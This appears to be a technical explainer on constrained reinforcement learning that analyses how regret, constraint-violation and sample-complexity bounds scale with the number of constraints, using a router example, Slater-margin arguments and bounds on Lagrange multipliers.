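# How regret and constraint-violation bounds in constrained reinforcement learning scale with the number of constraints

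## What do guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning bound, and where can the number of constraints enter?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of S states, A actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In constrained reinforcement learning, each action also carries m costs, and the agent has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of each cost under its own limit. This model is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, trace its classical treatment to Fox in 1966 and Altman in 1999, who turned it into a linear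 program for a planner that knows every transition probability.

An agent without that knowledge has to learn from experience, and theorists have proved many bounds on how much experience it needs. Some of these bounds grow like log m, and others like √m, m or m³. A few hundred constraints therefore add little to the experience required under some bounds but make it impractically large under others, so it matters which step of a proof introduces the factor and whether a different proof could avoid it.

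### Why m can be large

Communication networks are the clearest example of systems with many constraints. A base station serves many flows of data at once, and Bura, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Windex*, a scheduler for cellular networks, that a network can meet its average target while failing an individual user. They therefore set two limits for each user, a minimum throughput and a maximum time since last service. Their simulations include up to 60 users, for a total of 120 constraints. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) likewise list per-flow packet delays and link capacities among the reasons real systems have many constraints.

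Harm to people has the same structure. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximising expected outcomes does not guarantee individual safety, because someone may still do worse than under another available action. The paper penalises this harm in the objective. A CMDP can instead cap expected harm separately for each of m affected people, so that a benefit to one cannot offset an injury to another. Averaging over cases allows similar offsetting. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes "safety compensation" in language models, where the negative costs of safe answers offset the positive costs of unsafe ones under a single average limit.

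The number of constraints grows even faster when each group has its own limit. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) considers groups defined by race, gender and income. A policy can treat every racial group and every income group acceptably and still fail people in a particular combination of the two. With d such groupings there are 2^d intersectional groups, over a million for d = 20. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) allows a continuum of constraints, so any bound that grows with the number of constraints m gives no guarantee.

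### The problem, with a router as the example

An episode lasts H steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Write Vᵣ(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under π, Vᵢ(π) for the expected total of cost i, and bᵢ for the limit on that cost. The CMDP is then

maximise Vᵣ(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i = 1, …, m.

In many papers, m "constraint rewards" must stay above thresholds, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. In others, the process runs forever and step t is weighted by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1, so 1/(1−γ) replaces H.

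Take a router with H = 10 time slots in each episode and two flows to look after. In each slot it sends one packet: from flow 1, from flow 2, or from a queue of paid bulk traffic that earns a reward of 1. A flow that does not get the slot waits, at a cost of 1 to that flow. On average flow 1 may wait in at most 7 of the ten slots and flow 2 in at most 8. The best policy gives three slots to flow 1, two to flow 2 and the other five to bulk traffic, for a reward of 5. (The numbers are invented, and the example has a single state to keep the arithmetic visible. A real router would have queue lengths as states and would have to learn how they move.)

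How much room the limits leave matters to nearly every bound. The Slater margin ζ is the largest slack that one policy can leave in all constraints at once:

ζ = max over π of the smallest of the m slacks bᵢ − Vᵢ(π).

The router gets its margin by sending no bulk traffic. With 5.5 slots for flow 1 and 4.5 for flow 2, each flow waits 2.5 slots less than its limit, so ζ = 2.5. Now add a third flow with a waiting limit of 8 slots. Meeting all three limits takes seven slots, which leaves three to split equally, so ζ drops to 1. Adding a constraint can never raise ζ and often lowers it, so a bound that depends on 1/ζ but not explicitly on m may still get worse as constraints are added.

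### Prices and the primal-dual loop

Most of the algorithms in this literature turn the limits into prices. The Lagrange multiplier vector λ holds m non-negative numbers, one per constraint, and the Lagrangian subtracts the priced excesses from the reward:

L(π, λ) = Vᵣ(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

The policy is chosen to maximize L and the prices to minimize it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) relies on strong duality, a known result that solving the CMDP is equivalent to finding a saddle point of L. At a saddle point, changing the policy alone cannot raise L, and changing the prices alone cannot lower it. In the router with two flows, both optimal prices equal 1 because loosening either limit by one slot frees a slot for bulk traffic worth 1. This example does not show how large the prices can get when m is large.

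A primal-dual algorithm looks for the saddle point by alternation. For fixed prices the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of a single step, and any standard method can solve it. Then each price moves in proportion to the excess of its cost,

λᵢ ← λᵢ + η (Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ), cut off below at 0 and above at a cap U,

with a step size η. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, solve the priced problem outright in every round, while the version that Müller and colleagues describe shifts the policy gradually.

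Suppose the router starts with both prices at zero and η = 0.2. It sends only bulk packets, so both flows wait in all ten slots, and the excesses of 3 and 2 raise the prices to 0.6 and 0.4. Bulk traffic is still the best choice, so the prices rise again to 1.2 and 0.8. Serving flow 1 is now best, and it gets every slot. Its price falls to zero while the price of flow 2 rises to 1.2, so flow 2 gets every slot in the next round. No round comes close to the optimal split, but with a small enough step the average over many rounds approaches it. Such algorithms therefore usually output a mixture policy, which picks one of the rounds at random at the start of an episode and follows that round's policy throughout.

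### Regret, violation and cancellation

Suppose the agent learns on the job, playing policy πₖ in episode k for K episodes. Its regret is the total reward it gave up compared with π*, the best policy that respects the limits, and its constraint violation is the summed excess of the worst single cost:

Regret(K) = Σₖ (Vᵣ(π*) − Vᵣ(πₖ)),

Violation(K) = maxᵢ Σₖ (Vᵢ(πₖ) − bᵢ).

Both sums can contain negative terms, which can cancel positive ones. Suppose the router sends only bulk packets in odd episodes, and in even episodes gives six slots to flow 1 and four to flow 2. The odd episodes earn 10 and exceed the limits by 3 and 2. The even episodes earn nothing and undershoot the limits by the same amounts. After any even number of episodes, regret and violation are both zero, although both limits were exceeded in half of the episodes. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to these "error cancellations"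 in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). Müller and colleagues attribute them to the oscillation of the underlying method, not to a weakness in the analysis.

Strong regret and strong violation replace each term x with its positive part [x]₊ = max{x, 0} before summing, so negative terms cannot cancel positive ones. Over 100 episodes, the alternating router then has a strong regret of 250 and a strong violation of 150. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the same pair of violation measures, again taking the maximum over the m constraints after summing over episodes. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020), Singh, Gupta and Shroff instead keep a separate regret for each cost, so that a designer can ask for tighter bounds on the costs that matter most.

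### Sample complexity, and how to convert

When only the final policy matters, an algorithm can be judged by its sample complexity, the number of samples or episodes it needs to output a good policy with probability at least 1 − δ. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues call a policy good if its reward is within ε of optimal and each of its m costs is at most ε over its limit, so all m + 1 conditions must hold together with that probability. The samples may come from whole episodes or from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses.

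Vaswani and colleagues call the version with the ε allowance relaxed feasibility. Under strict feasibility, the output may not exceed any limit, though its reward may still fall short by ε. For ε = 0.1, the router's flows may wait up to 7.1 and 8.1 slots under relaxed feasibility, but only 7 and 8 under strict feasibility. An algorithm that knows the costs only approximately must aim below the true limits to be strictly feasible, which requires some slack, measured by ζ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the same distinction to regret.

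A regret bound yields a sample complexity almost for free. The expected reward and costs of a uniform mixture of π₁, …, π_K are the averages over the K episodes, so its errors are Regret(K)/K and Violation(K)/K. Suppose both averages are at most √(mC/K), where C collects the dependence on S, A and H. They fall below ε once

K ≥ mC/ε².

The total regret over those K episodes is K·√(mC/K) = √(mCK). A factor m in samples therefore corresponds to √m in regret, and comparing the two without converting often makes results appear to disagree when they don't. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the general rule, which goes back to *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018): regret of f·K^(1−α) becomes roughly (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes. In the unconstrained example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), regret of order √(SAH³K) gives about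 SAH³/ε² episodes. Some constrained bounds have a factor m³ in samples, which would be m^(3/2) in regret. At m = 100, a factor m³ multiplies the number of samples by a million, while a factor m multiplies it by a hundred.

The guarantee here depends on using the mixture. The classic argument instead picks the policy of one random episode, and *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) notes that this achieves only a constant success probability, whereas a mixture keeps the full 1 − δ of a high-probability regret bound. Constraints widen the gap between a single draw and the mixture. One of the alternating router's two policies breaks both limits and the other earns nothing, yet their mixture is exactly optimal in expectation. Strong bounds help a single draw, but the resulting guarantee weakens as m grows. (The following calculation does not come from a cited paper.) If each cost has an average positive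 excess of at most v, then by Markov's inequality the drawn policy exceeds a given limit by more than ε with probability at most v/ε. Summing over all m limits, the probability that it exceeds at least one of them by more than ε is at most mv/ε. A mixture guarantee may therefore not be enough for users who need every episode to be acceptable, not only the average one. Eaton and colleagues suggest constraining the positive part of each excess, so that slack in one policy of the mixture cannot cancel a violation in another.

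Converting a sample-complexity bound into a regret bound loses more. An agent can use its first episodes to find an ε-optimal policy and play it afterwards. Jin and colleagues calculate that a sample complexity proportional to 1/ε⁴ then gives regret of order T^(4/5) over T steps, well above the usual √T. For a sample complexity of mC/ε² episodes, the same calculation gives regret of order (mC)^(1/3)·K^(2/3), ignoring factors of H. This bound is worse than √(mCK) whenever K exceeds mC, even though its exponent of m is smaller.

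### Conventions that change the power of m

Two theorems about the same algorithm can show different powers of m because their authors measured different things. One choice is how to combine m excesses into a single number. Müller and colleagues take the worst one. Qiu and colleagues take the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, after adding up each cost over all episodes, so cancellation across episodes remains possible. Sums of all m excesses tend to turn up inside proofs. For a vector v of m non-negative excesses,

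worst(v) ≤ Euclidean(v) ≤ √m · worst(v), and sum(v) ≤ m · worst(v).

When a proof converts one measure of constraint violation into another, its bound includes the conversion factor even if the problem doesn't require it. For example, one step in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) bounds the sum of the violations by m times the largest one, where m is the number of constraints. This bound is tight when all the violations are equal, but too large by a factor of m when only one constraint is violated.

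Papers also differ in how they scale the costs. Most commonly, each cost lies in [0,1] at every step and each limit in [0,H], as in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025). Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the whole vector of m costs to lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 1, and they measure error as the Euclidean distance to the set of permitted cost vectors. If all m costs can reach 1 together, the vector can have length √m, and a user has to divide every cost by √m before the theorem applies. Miryoosefi and Jin note in a footnote to their comparison of sample complexities that three of the earlier results used a different normalisation, and that two of those are no better than the displayed figures after adaptation. Qiu and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the largest values of the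 m costs sum to at most 1. They present this as a simplification without loss of generality, and no m appears in their bound. If each cost ranges over [0,1], a user has to divide the costs by m to apply the theorem, and the violation bound in the original units is then m times the stated one.

Suppose a network has m = 100 flows, and a policy makes each wait 0.1 slots longer than its limit. The table gives the policy's violation under five conventions.

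| Scale of the costs | How the excesses are combined | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| each cost in [0,1] | sum | 10 |
| each cost in [0,1] | Euclidean norm | 1 |
| each cost in [0,1] | worst constraint | 0.1 |
| cost vector in the unit ball | Euclidean norm | 0.1 |
| costs sum to at most 1 | Euclidean norm | 0.01 |

The largest entry is a thousand times the smallest. Since sample complexities usually grow like 1/ε², a reader who ignored the conventions could misjudge the number of samples needed by a factor of a million. The two equal entries of 0.1 can also mislead, because they agree only because all flows here exceed their limits by the same amount. A guarantee of 0.1 in the unit ball would still allow one flow to wait a full slot too long while the other 99 stay within their limits. Keeping every flow's violation to 0.1 in the original units requires a guarantee of 0.01 in the unit ball,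 which takes a hundred times as many samples at the 1/ε² rate.

Logarithmic factors are easier to overlook because Õ notation omits them. Miryoosefi and Jin's Õ, for example, absorbs a term log(mSAH/(εδ)). This is harmless for a hundred constraints. The sampling budget of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues depends on m only through log(12(m+2)SAH/δ). With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 13.5 for one constraint and 17.0 for a hundred, an increase of 26 per cent. But with the 2^d groups of Eaton and colleagues, log m is proportional to d, the number of groupings, so a bound that hides log m hides its whole dependence on d.

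### Where m can enter a proof

Once the conventions match, five steps remain at which a factor of m can arise.

- Estimation: the learner has to estimate m costs as well as the reward from the same data, and all the estimates must be accurate at once.
- The price update: its dual regret, meaning how much worse the sequence of prices did than the best fixed price vector in hindsight, can depend on the number of prices and on the shape of the region that contains them.
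- The range of the price-weighted reward: r − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ can stretch far outside [0,1] when many prices are positive, and wider ranges need more samples.
- A cover over prices: some simulator-based proofs confine the prices to a finite grid so that they can treat every grid point separately, and the number of points grows exponentially with m.
- Tightened limits: an algorithm that must satisfy every constraint exactly aims below all m limits, and the reward it forgoes depends on the prices of those limits and on ζ.

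## Why does estimating many constraints cost only a logarithm?

Suppose an agent follows one fixed policy and wants to know the mean of one cost that always lies between 0 and 1. It takes n independent observations and averages them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average is wrong by more than ε:

P(|average − mean| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

If an agent accepts a failure probability of δ, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n shows that it needs log(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185, rounded up.

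With m costs, the agent lets each estimate fail with probability δ/m. The union bound then keeps the probability of any failure at or below m·(δ/m) = δ, however the costs depend on one another, and the number of observations becomes

n = log(2m/δ)/(2ε²).

A hundred costs need 415 observations and ten thousand need 645. Every further factor of 100 in m adds another 230.

This works only if each observation shows all m costs. An agent that could measure just one cost at a time would have to repeat the whole procedure m times. Bounded costs matter too, because they make the failure probability fall exponentially in n. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 1/(4nε²) instead, and the same division of δ would then require m/(4δε²) observations, or 50,000 for a hundred costs. (This comparison does not come from a cited paper.)

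### From one policy to every policy

A learner chooses its policy after seeing the data, and a policy can look safe merely because of chance errors in them. The estimates therefore have to be accurate for every policy the learner might choose. A small problem with S = 20 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps has 5²⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Dividing δ among them would add 200·log 5 ≈ 322 to the logarithm, whereas a hundred constraints add only log 100 ≈ 4.6. This calculation, too, does not come from a cited paper.

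HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues avoid counting policies. They estimate the transition probabilities, from which the expected costs of any policy follow. Their simulator algorithm draws n next states for each state and action, and takes the observed frequencies P̂(s′|s,a) as its estimate. Around each frequency it puts an interval that contains the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ_P. With L = log(4/δ_P), the half-width of the interval is the smaller of

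√(2P̂(1−P̂)L/n) + 2L/(3n) and √(L/(2n)).

The second expression is Hoeffding's bound. The first comes from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance and is tighter for rare transitions.

A constrained learner that plans with P̂ alone may find that no policy meets its limits, whereas an unconstrained learner can always find a best policy for the estimated model. Suppose the safest action enters a bad state with probability 0.2, and the limit is also 0.2. The estimate would exceed 0.2 in about half of all data sets, and no policy would then appear to meet the limit. The algorithm therefore plans optimistically by choosing both a policy and a transition model within the intervals to maximise reward while meeting all m limits. If the true model lies inside the intervals, this optimistic problem has a solution whenever the true problem does.

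For a known model, planning is a linear program in μ(s,a,h), the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. Once the model is a choice as well, the equations contain products of the two unknowns, P′ and μ. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues replace each product by a single variable, q(s,a,s′,h) = P′(s′|s,a)·μ(s,a,h). The intervals then become linear conditions on q, for example

q(s,a,s′,h) ≤ (P̂(s′|s,a) + β(s,a,s′)) · Σ_y q(s,a,y,h),

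where β is the half-width. They call the result an extended linear program. In the small problem above it has 20,000 variables and 40,000 interval conditions, and each constraint adds a single row.

### How the budget arises

The central step is Lemma 2 of the paper. For any policy π, it bounds the difference between the expected reward in the true model and in the model that the planner picked:

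|V^π − Ṽ^π| ≤ √(32·S·H³·L/n).

The same bound holds for each cost. (The lemma as printed omits the factor L, but the proof of the main theorem restores it.)

The error in an episode's total is a sum of one-step errors. At each step, the S possible next states each contribute an error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines these into √(S/n) times the standard deviation of the reward still to come. Because the episode's total lies between 0 and H, the variances of the H steps sum to at most H². The resulting error bound is smaller by a factor of √H than the bound of order H²·√(S/n) obtained by bounding each standard deviation by H.

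The theorem follows quickly. The planned reward is at least the true optimum, because the planner could have chosen the true model and the best policy. The real reward of the chosen policy then falls short by at most twice the error in Lemma 2. Each planned cost respects its limit, so each real cost exceeds it by at most one such error. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues apply the lemma twice for the reward and once for each cost, and a union bound over these m + 2 statements puts m into the logarithm. The total number of samples is

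(256/ε²) · S²A · H³ · log(12(m+2)SAH/δ),

for ε below (2/9)·√(H/S), which is 0.157 in the small problem. The table gives the budget there for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Constraints m | Logarithm | Samples | Relative to m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 100 | 17.0 | 8.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 21.6 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.2 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.94 |

The worst-case constants make the absolute numbers, such as 690 billion samples for a problem with 20 states, useless as practical advice, but the last column shows that ten thousand constraints require 1.6 times as many samples as one. The paper's experiments don't test this, since each of their grid worlds has a single constraint. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the method to discounted problems and again attributes the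 logarithm to a union bound over the reward and the costs.

### Learning without a simulator

The same paper has an online version for agents that can only act and observe. At the start of each episode, the agent recomputes its frequencies and intervals from everything it has seen, solves the extended linear program, and follows the resulting policy for H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of the optimal reward and of every limit in all but

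Õ((S²AH²/ε²) · log((m+1)/δ))

episodes. In steps, this is S²AH³/ε², the same order as the simulator budget.

The proof compares the number of times the agent has visited each state-action pair with the expected number of visits under the current policy. The policy can be bad only if too many of the pairs that matter under it have too few past visits. Following the policy adds visits to those pairs, so this can't happen often. The guarantee limits the number of bad episodes, but it doesn't cover when they occur or how badly they violate the constraints. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta use a similar linear program to bound regret.

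### What the extra factor of S buys

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' bound scales with S²A, whereas the best unconstrained bounds scale with SA. An unconstrained analysis can focus on the optimal policy, which Bellman's equation characterises state by state. That equation doesn't characterise the optimal policy of a CMDP, so they require accuracy for all policies at once.

The Lagrange multipliers do not affect the bound on estimation error. A learner that combines the reward and the costs into one Lagrangian reward multiplies any error in cost i by λᵢ. In Lemma 2, each cost instead stays on its own scale from 0 to 1. The linear program does have multipliers, as its dual variables, but the error bound is the same whatever their values. The Slater margin ζ is also absent because, under relaxed feasibility, the theorem requires only one policy that meets the limits, even with no slack.

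Constrained learning does not inherently require the extra factor of S. For a single constraint under relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues need only SA/((1−γ)³ε²) simulator samples, up to logarithms, which matches the unconstrained rate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* obtains SAH³/ε² for online learning. With 20 states, removing a factor of S far outweighs the factor of 1.6 that ten thousand constraints add. But Vaswani and colleagues add the constraints to the reward, weighted by Lagrange multipliers, so the size and number of the multipliers matter again in their analysis.

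### When the costs are known, m drops out

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues state in a footnote that only the transitions are unknown, so the agent knows the reward and all m costs of every state and action. Their union bound over m + 2 statements is then unnecessary, an observation that does not come from a cited paper. Every inequality behind Lemma 2 follows from a single event, that the true transition probabilities lie inside their S²A intervals. When this event occurs, the bound holds for the reward and every cost together. Setting δ_P = δ/(S²A) is therefore enough, and L becomes log(4S²A/δ), which is 12.0 in the small problem for any number of constraints.

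Zhang, Peng and colleagues had already reached the general conclusion for a continuum of constraints. When the costs are known, their method needs on the order of S²A²/(ε²(1−γ)³) simulator samples, up to logarithmic factors, and they remark that the set of constraints does not affect this bound.

A cruder calculation, which also doesn't come from a cited paper but uses standard ingredients, makes the reason easier to see. It measures the error in an estimated next-state distribution P̂ by its ℓ1 distance from the true distribution P, which is the sum of |P̂(s′) − P(s′)| over all next states s′. Half of this sum is the total variation distance, which, as *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) explains, controls the error in the mean of every bounded function at once. Each remaining cost is a bounded function of the next state, so one bound on the distance covers all possible costs.

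The bound itself comes from another union bound. The ℓ1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and there are 2^S such sets. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each set, for each of the SA pairs, gives a distance of at most

β = √(2(S·log 2 + log(SA/δ))/n)

for all pairs together, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor S is thus the logarithm of the number of sets. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) has the same form of result: total variation error ε on S outcomes takes about (log(1/δ) + S/2)/ε² samples.

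Now let the planner choose any model within β of P̂, which puts it within 2β of the truth. With j steps left, the remaining cost lies between 0 and j, so the one-step error is at most jβ. These errors sum to at most βH²/2 over an episode. Setting that equal to ε gives

n = H⁴·(S·log 2 + log(SA/δ))/(2ε²)

samples for each state and action, with no m anywhere. In the small problem this is 10.7 million per pair, or 1.07 billion in total, for one constraint or infinitely many. The bound has H⁴ where HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues have H³, but its constants are so much smaller that it stays below theirs until episodes reach about ten thousand steps.

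*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a sharper version of the same idea. It covers all reward functions at once by bounding the error (P̂ − P)V for every possible vector V. The bound again has a factor of S under the square root.

The number of extra samples this uniformity requires depends on how many next states are possible, which can be far fewer than S. When each state and action has at most two successors, Zhang, Peng and colleagues show that SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, even for a continuum of constraints. A queue that changes by at most one packet per step has three successors, however many lengths it can take. If the agent knows this, S·log 2 falls to 3·log 2, which for a queue with 20 possible lengths is a drop from 13.9 to 2.1.

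Constraints that need no extra samples can still need computation. Zhang, Peng and colleagues solve their problem by starting with a single constraint and repeatedly adding the most violated one to the linear program. Their bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the dimension of the constraint set. In their experiments the method was far faster than putting a grid over the constraints, and they suspect the bound is loose.

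### When the costs have to be measured, log m returns

Often an agent sees only noisy samples of its costs. The closest published comparison is in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020), where an agent explores without any reward and must then find a near-optimal policy for each of N tasks. If the agent is given the true reward functions after exploring, it can succeed with a number of episodes that does not depend on N, such as the H⁵S²A/ε² bound from earlier work by Jin and colleagues. Zhang, Ma and Singla prove that an agent that sees only sampled rewards needs at least of order log(N)·H²SA/ε² episodes. Their algorithm needs log(N)·H⁵SA/ε², up to other logarithms.

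Their lower bound uses a problem in which every action leads to every state with probability 1/S. The agent knows this, so it only has to learn the rewards. One reward function adds SA unknown numbers to the S²A transition probabilities, which is negligible, but N reward functions add SAN. This result does not determine how learning scales with the number of constraints, because a CMDP requires one policy that satisfies m limits, whereas their agent needs a separate good policy for each task.

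The calculation with the ℓ1 distance shows how little the logarithm may weigh. (This extension is again not from a cited paper.) Suppose each simulator call also returns a noisy value of every cost, and the planner uses the lowest cost consistent with the data. Allot half of ε and half of δ to the transitions and half to the costs. Hoeffding's inequality for the m·SA average costs then requires

8H²·log(4mSA/δ)/ε²

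samples per pair. In the small problem this is 0.7 million for one constraint and 1.5 million for ten thousand. The transitions require 44 million. The same samples serve both purposes, so the agent needs only the larger number, and it stays at 44 million until m reaches about 10²³⁶. The bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues makes m look more expensive because it multiplies log m by S²AH³.

For N tasks, the algorithm of Zhang, Ma and Singla replaces a factor of S with log N, and log 10,000 is only 9.2. A constrained learner can't simply treat its reward and m constraint functions as m + 1 tasks, because it doesn't know the optimal Lagrange multipliers in advance. It would have to treat every point on a grid of multiplier vectors as a task, and the logarithm of the number of points grows in proportion to m.

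## How large can the Lagrange multipliers become when there are many constraints?

A grid of Lagrange multiplier vectors is useful only if it contains a point close to the optimal multipliers, so its extent depends on how large those multipliers can be. For a fixed Slater margin ζ, the sum of the optimal multipliers has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of constraints m, even though each constraint adds a multiplier.

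### The margin bounds the sum

Let π* be the best policy that meets the limits, λ* the optimal price vector, and π̄ a policy that leaves slack of at least ζ in every constraint. By strong duality, Vᵣ(π*) equals the largest value of L(π, λ*) over all policies π. The value at π̄ can't be larger, so

Vᵣ(π*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) = Vᵣ(π̄) + Σᵢ λᵢ*(bᵢ − Vᵢ(π̄)).

Every bracket is at least ζ and no price is negative, so the sum on the right is at least ζ·Σᵢ λᵢ*. Rearranging gives

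Σᵢ λᵢ* ≤ (Vᵣ(π*) − Vᵣ(π̄))/ζ ≤ H/ζ.

In the router example with two flows, the best policy has a total reward of 5, and the policy with slack 2.5 has a total reward of 0. The bound on the sum of the two optimal multipliers is therefore 5/2.5 = 2, which equals their actual sum. The cruder bound H/ζ is 4.

The number of constraints drops out because a single policy has slack in all of them at once. Suppose instead that each constraint had its own policy, with slack ζ in that constraint and none in the others. The same argument would then bound each price by H/ζ, but their sum only by mH/ζ. (This variant does not come from a cited paper.)

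Strong duality is the only step that is specific to CMDPs. Neither the objective nor the set of permitted policies is convex, so the usual theorems for convex problems don't apply directly. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits the result to Altman's 1999 book, and extends an earlier bound on the multiplier from one constraint to several. The rest is standard optimisation theory. Qiu and colleagues use a 2009 lemma by Nedić and Ozdaglar to show that the multipliers are bounded, and *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) uses the same ratio of value gap to smallest slack for bandits, which are decision problems without changing states. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), which covers learning from a fixed data set, bounds the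 sum of the multipliers directly. Its bound of 1/ζ is what the formula above gives when the total reward is between 0 and 1.

The bound doesn't depend on m only if ζ stays fixed as m grows. When the third flow joins the router and ζ falls to 1, the sum of the optimal multipliers rises from 2 to 3. If m flows together leave a fixed number of slots for bulk traffic, ζ falls as 1/m and the multipliers sum to m.

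### One limit entered a hundred times

The largest price and the Euclidean norm never exceed the sum, so all three are at most H/ζ, however many constraints there are. They can still differ greatly from one another, as a duplicated constraint shows. (The example does not come from a cited paper.)

Suppose an operator enters the waiting limit of flow 1 a hundred times by mistake. The same policies remain permitted, so ζ doesn't change. The Lagrangian contains the hundred prices only through their total, because each one multiplies the same excess:

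Σⱼ λⱼ(V₁(π) − 7) = (Σⱼ λⱼ)·(V₁(π) − 7).

The optimal multipliers still sum to 1, and every way of dividing that total among the copies is optimal. The table compares two such divisions with a vector that sets all hundred multipliers to 1.

| Prices of the 100 copies | Largest | Euclidean norm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one copy, 0 on the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 on each copy | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
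| 1 on each copy | 1 | 10 | 100 |

With the multipliers in the last row, each slot that flow 1 waits incurs a penalty of 100, although a bulk packet yields a reward of only 1. A bound on the largest multiplier alone can't exclude this vector, because its largest entry equals the first row's.

### The box is much larger than the region that contains λ*

Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, prove the Slater bound for a model estimated from simulator samples. Under strict feasibility, they allow estimation errors and tightened limits to use up half of the margin, which leaves slack of at least ζ/2 in the estimated model. The proof of their Lemma 7 then reaches

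Σᵢ λᵢ* ≤ 2(1 + ω)/(ζ(1−γ)),

where ω ≤ 1 is the maximum size of a small random bonus added to the reward. The next line of the proof keeps only the weaker conclusion that the largest price is at most this number, and the lemma states only that.

Under relaxed feasibility, the same lemma needs no Slater margin. The algorithm loosens every limit by ε′, so a policy that only just meets the original limits has slack ε′, and estimation errors reduce this slack by at most half. The sum of the multipliers is then at most 2(1 + ω)/(ε′(1−γ)). Adding constraints cannot worsen this bound as long as some policy still meets all the original limits. However, ε′ is proportional to the target accuracy ε, so the bound grows as the target becomes stricter.

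Because the lemma bounds only the largest price, the algorithm of Buckley and colleagues lets each price vary separately between 0 and a cap U. The permitted price vectors form a box, [0,U]^m. Its diameter is U√m, and the prices at its far corner sum to mU. The proof of the lemma would justify a much smaller region,

λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Σᵢ λᵢ ≤ U,

whose diameter is √2·U for any m ≥ 2. This region fills only 1/m! of the box's volume, which for ten constraints is one part in 3.6 million. (The comparison of the two regions does not come from a cited paper.)

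The difference affects other steps of the proof. When costs lie in [0,1], the multiplier-weighted costs in the one-step reward can total as much as mU in the box, but no more than U in the smaller region. Moving all m limits by 2Δ changes the optimal reward by at most 2Δ·Σᵢ λᵢ*, and the proof of Lemma 7 would bound this sum without a factor of m. Buckley and colleagues instead replace the sum with m times a single multiplier, which contributes to the factor m³ in their strict-feasibility bound.

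*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) also proves that the optimal multiplier vector is bounded under Slater's condition, and then works with the box [0,(H+1)/ζ]^m. Its analysis uses the box to penalise policies that violate the constraints. A policy's penalty is largest when the multiplier on every violated constraint is at its maximum, (H+1)/ζ, so the largest penalty is (H+1)/ζ times the sum of the violations.

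A proof that needs to control only the worst violation can use the smaller region. (This argument, too, does not come from a cited paper.) Let w be a policy's worst excess, and suppose an algorithm guarantees

Vᵣ(π*) − Vᵣ(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ) ≤ β

for every price vector in that region. Putting the whole budget U on the worst constraint turns the sum into U·w. Exceeding every limit by at most w can raise the reward above the optimum by at most w·Σᵢ λᵢ*, so

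w ≤ β/(U − Σᵢ λᵢ*).

The cap U must exceed the sum of the optimal multipliers, and the Slater bound provides such a cap without a factor of m. The box is therefore unnecessary for this purpose, though it can be convenient because an algorithm can clip each multiplier separately.

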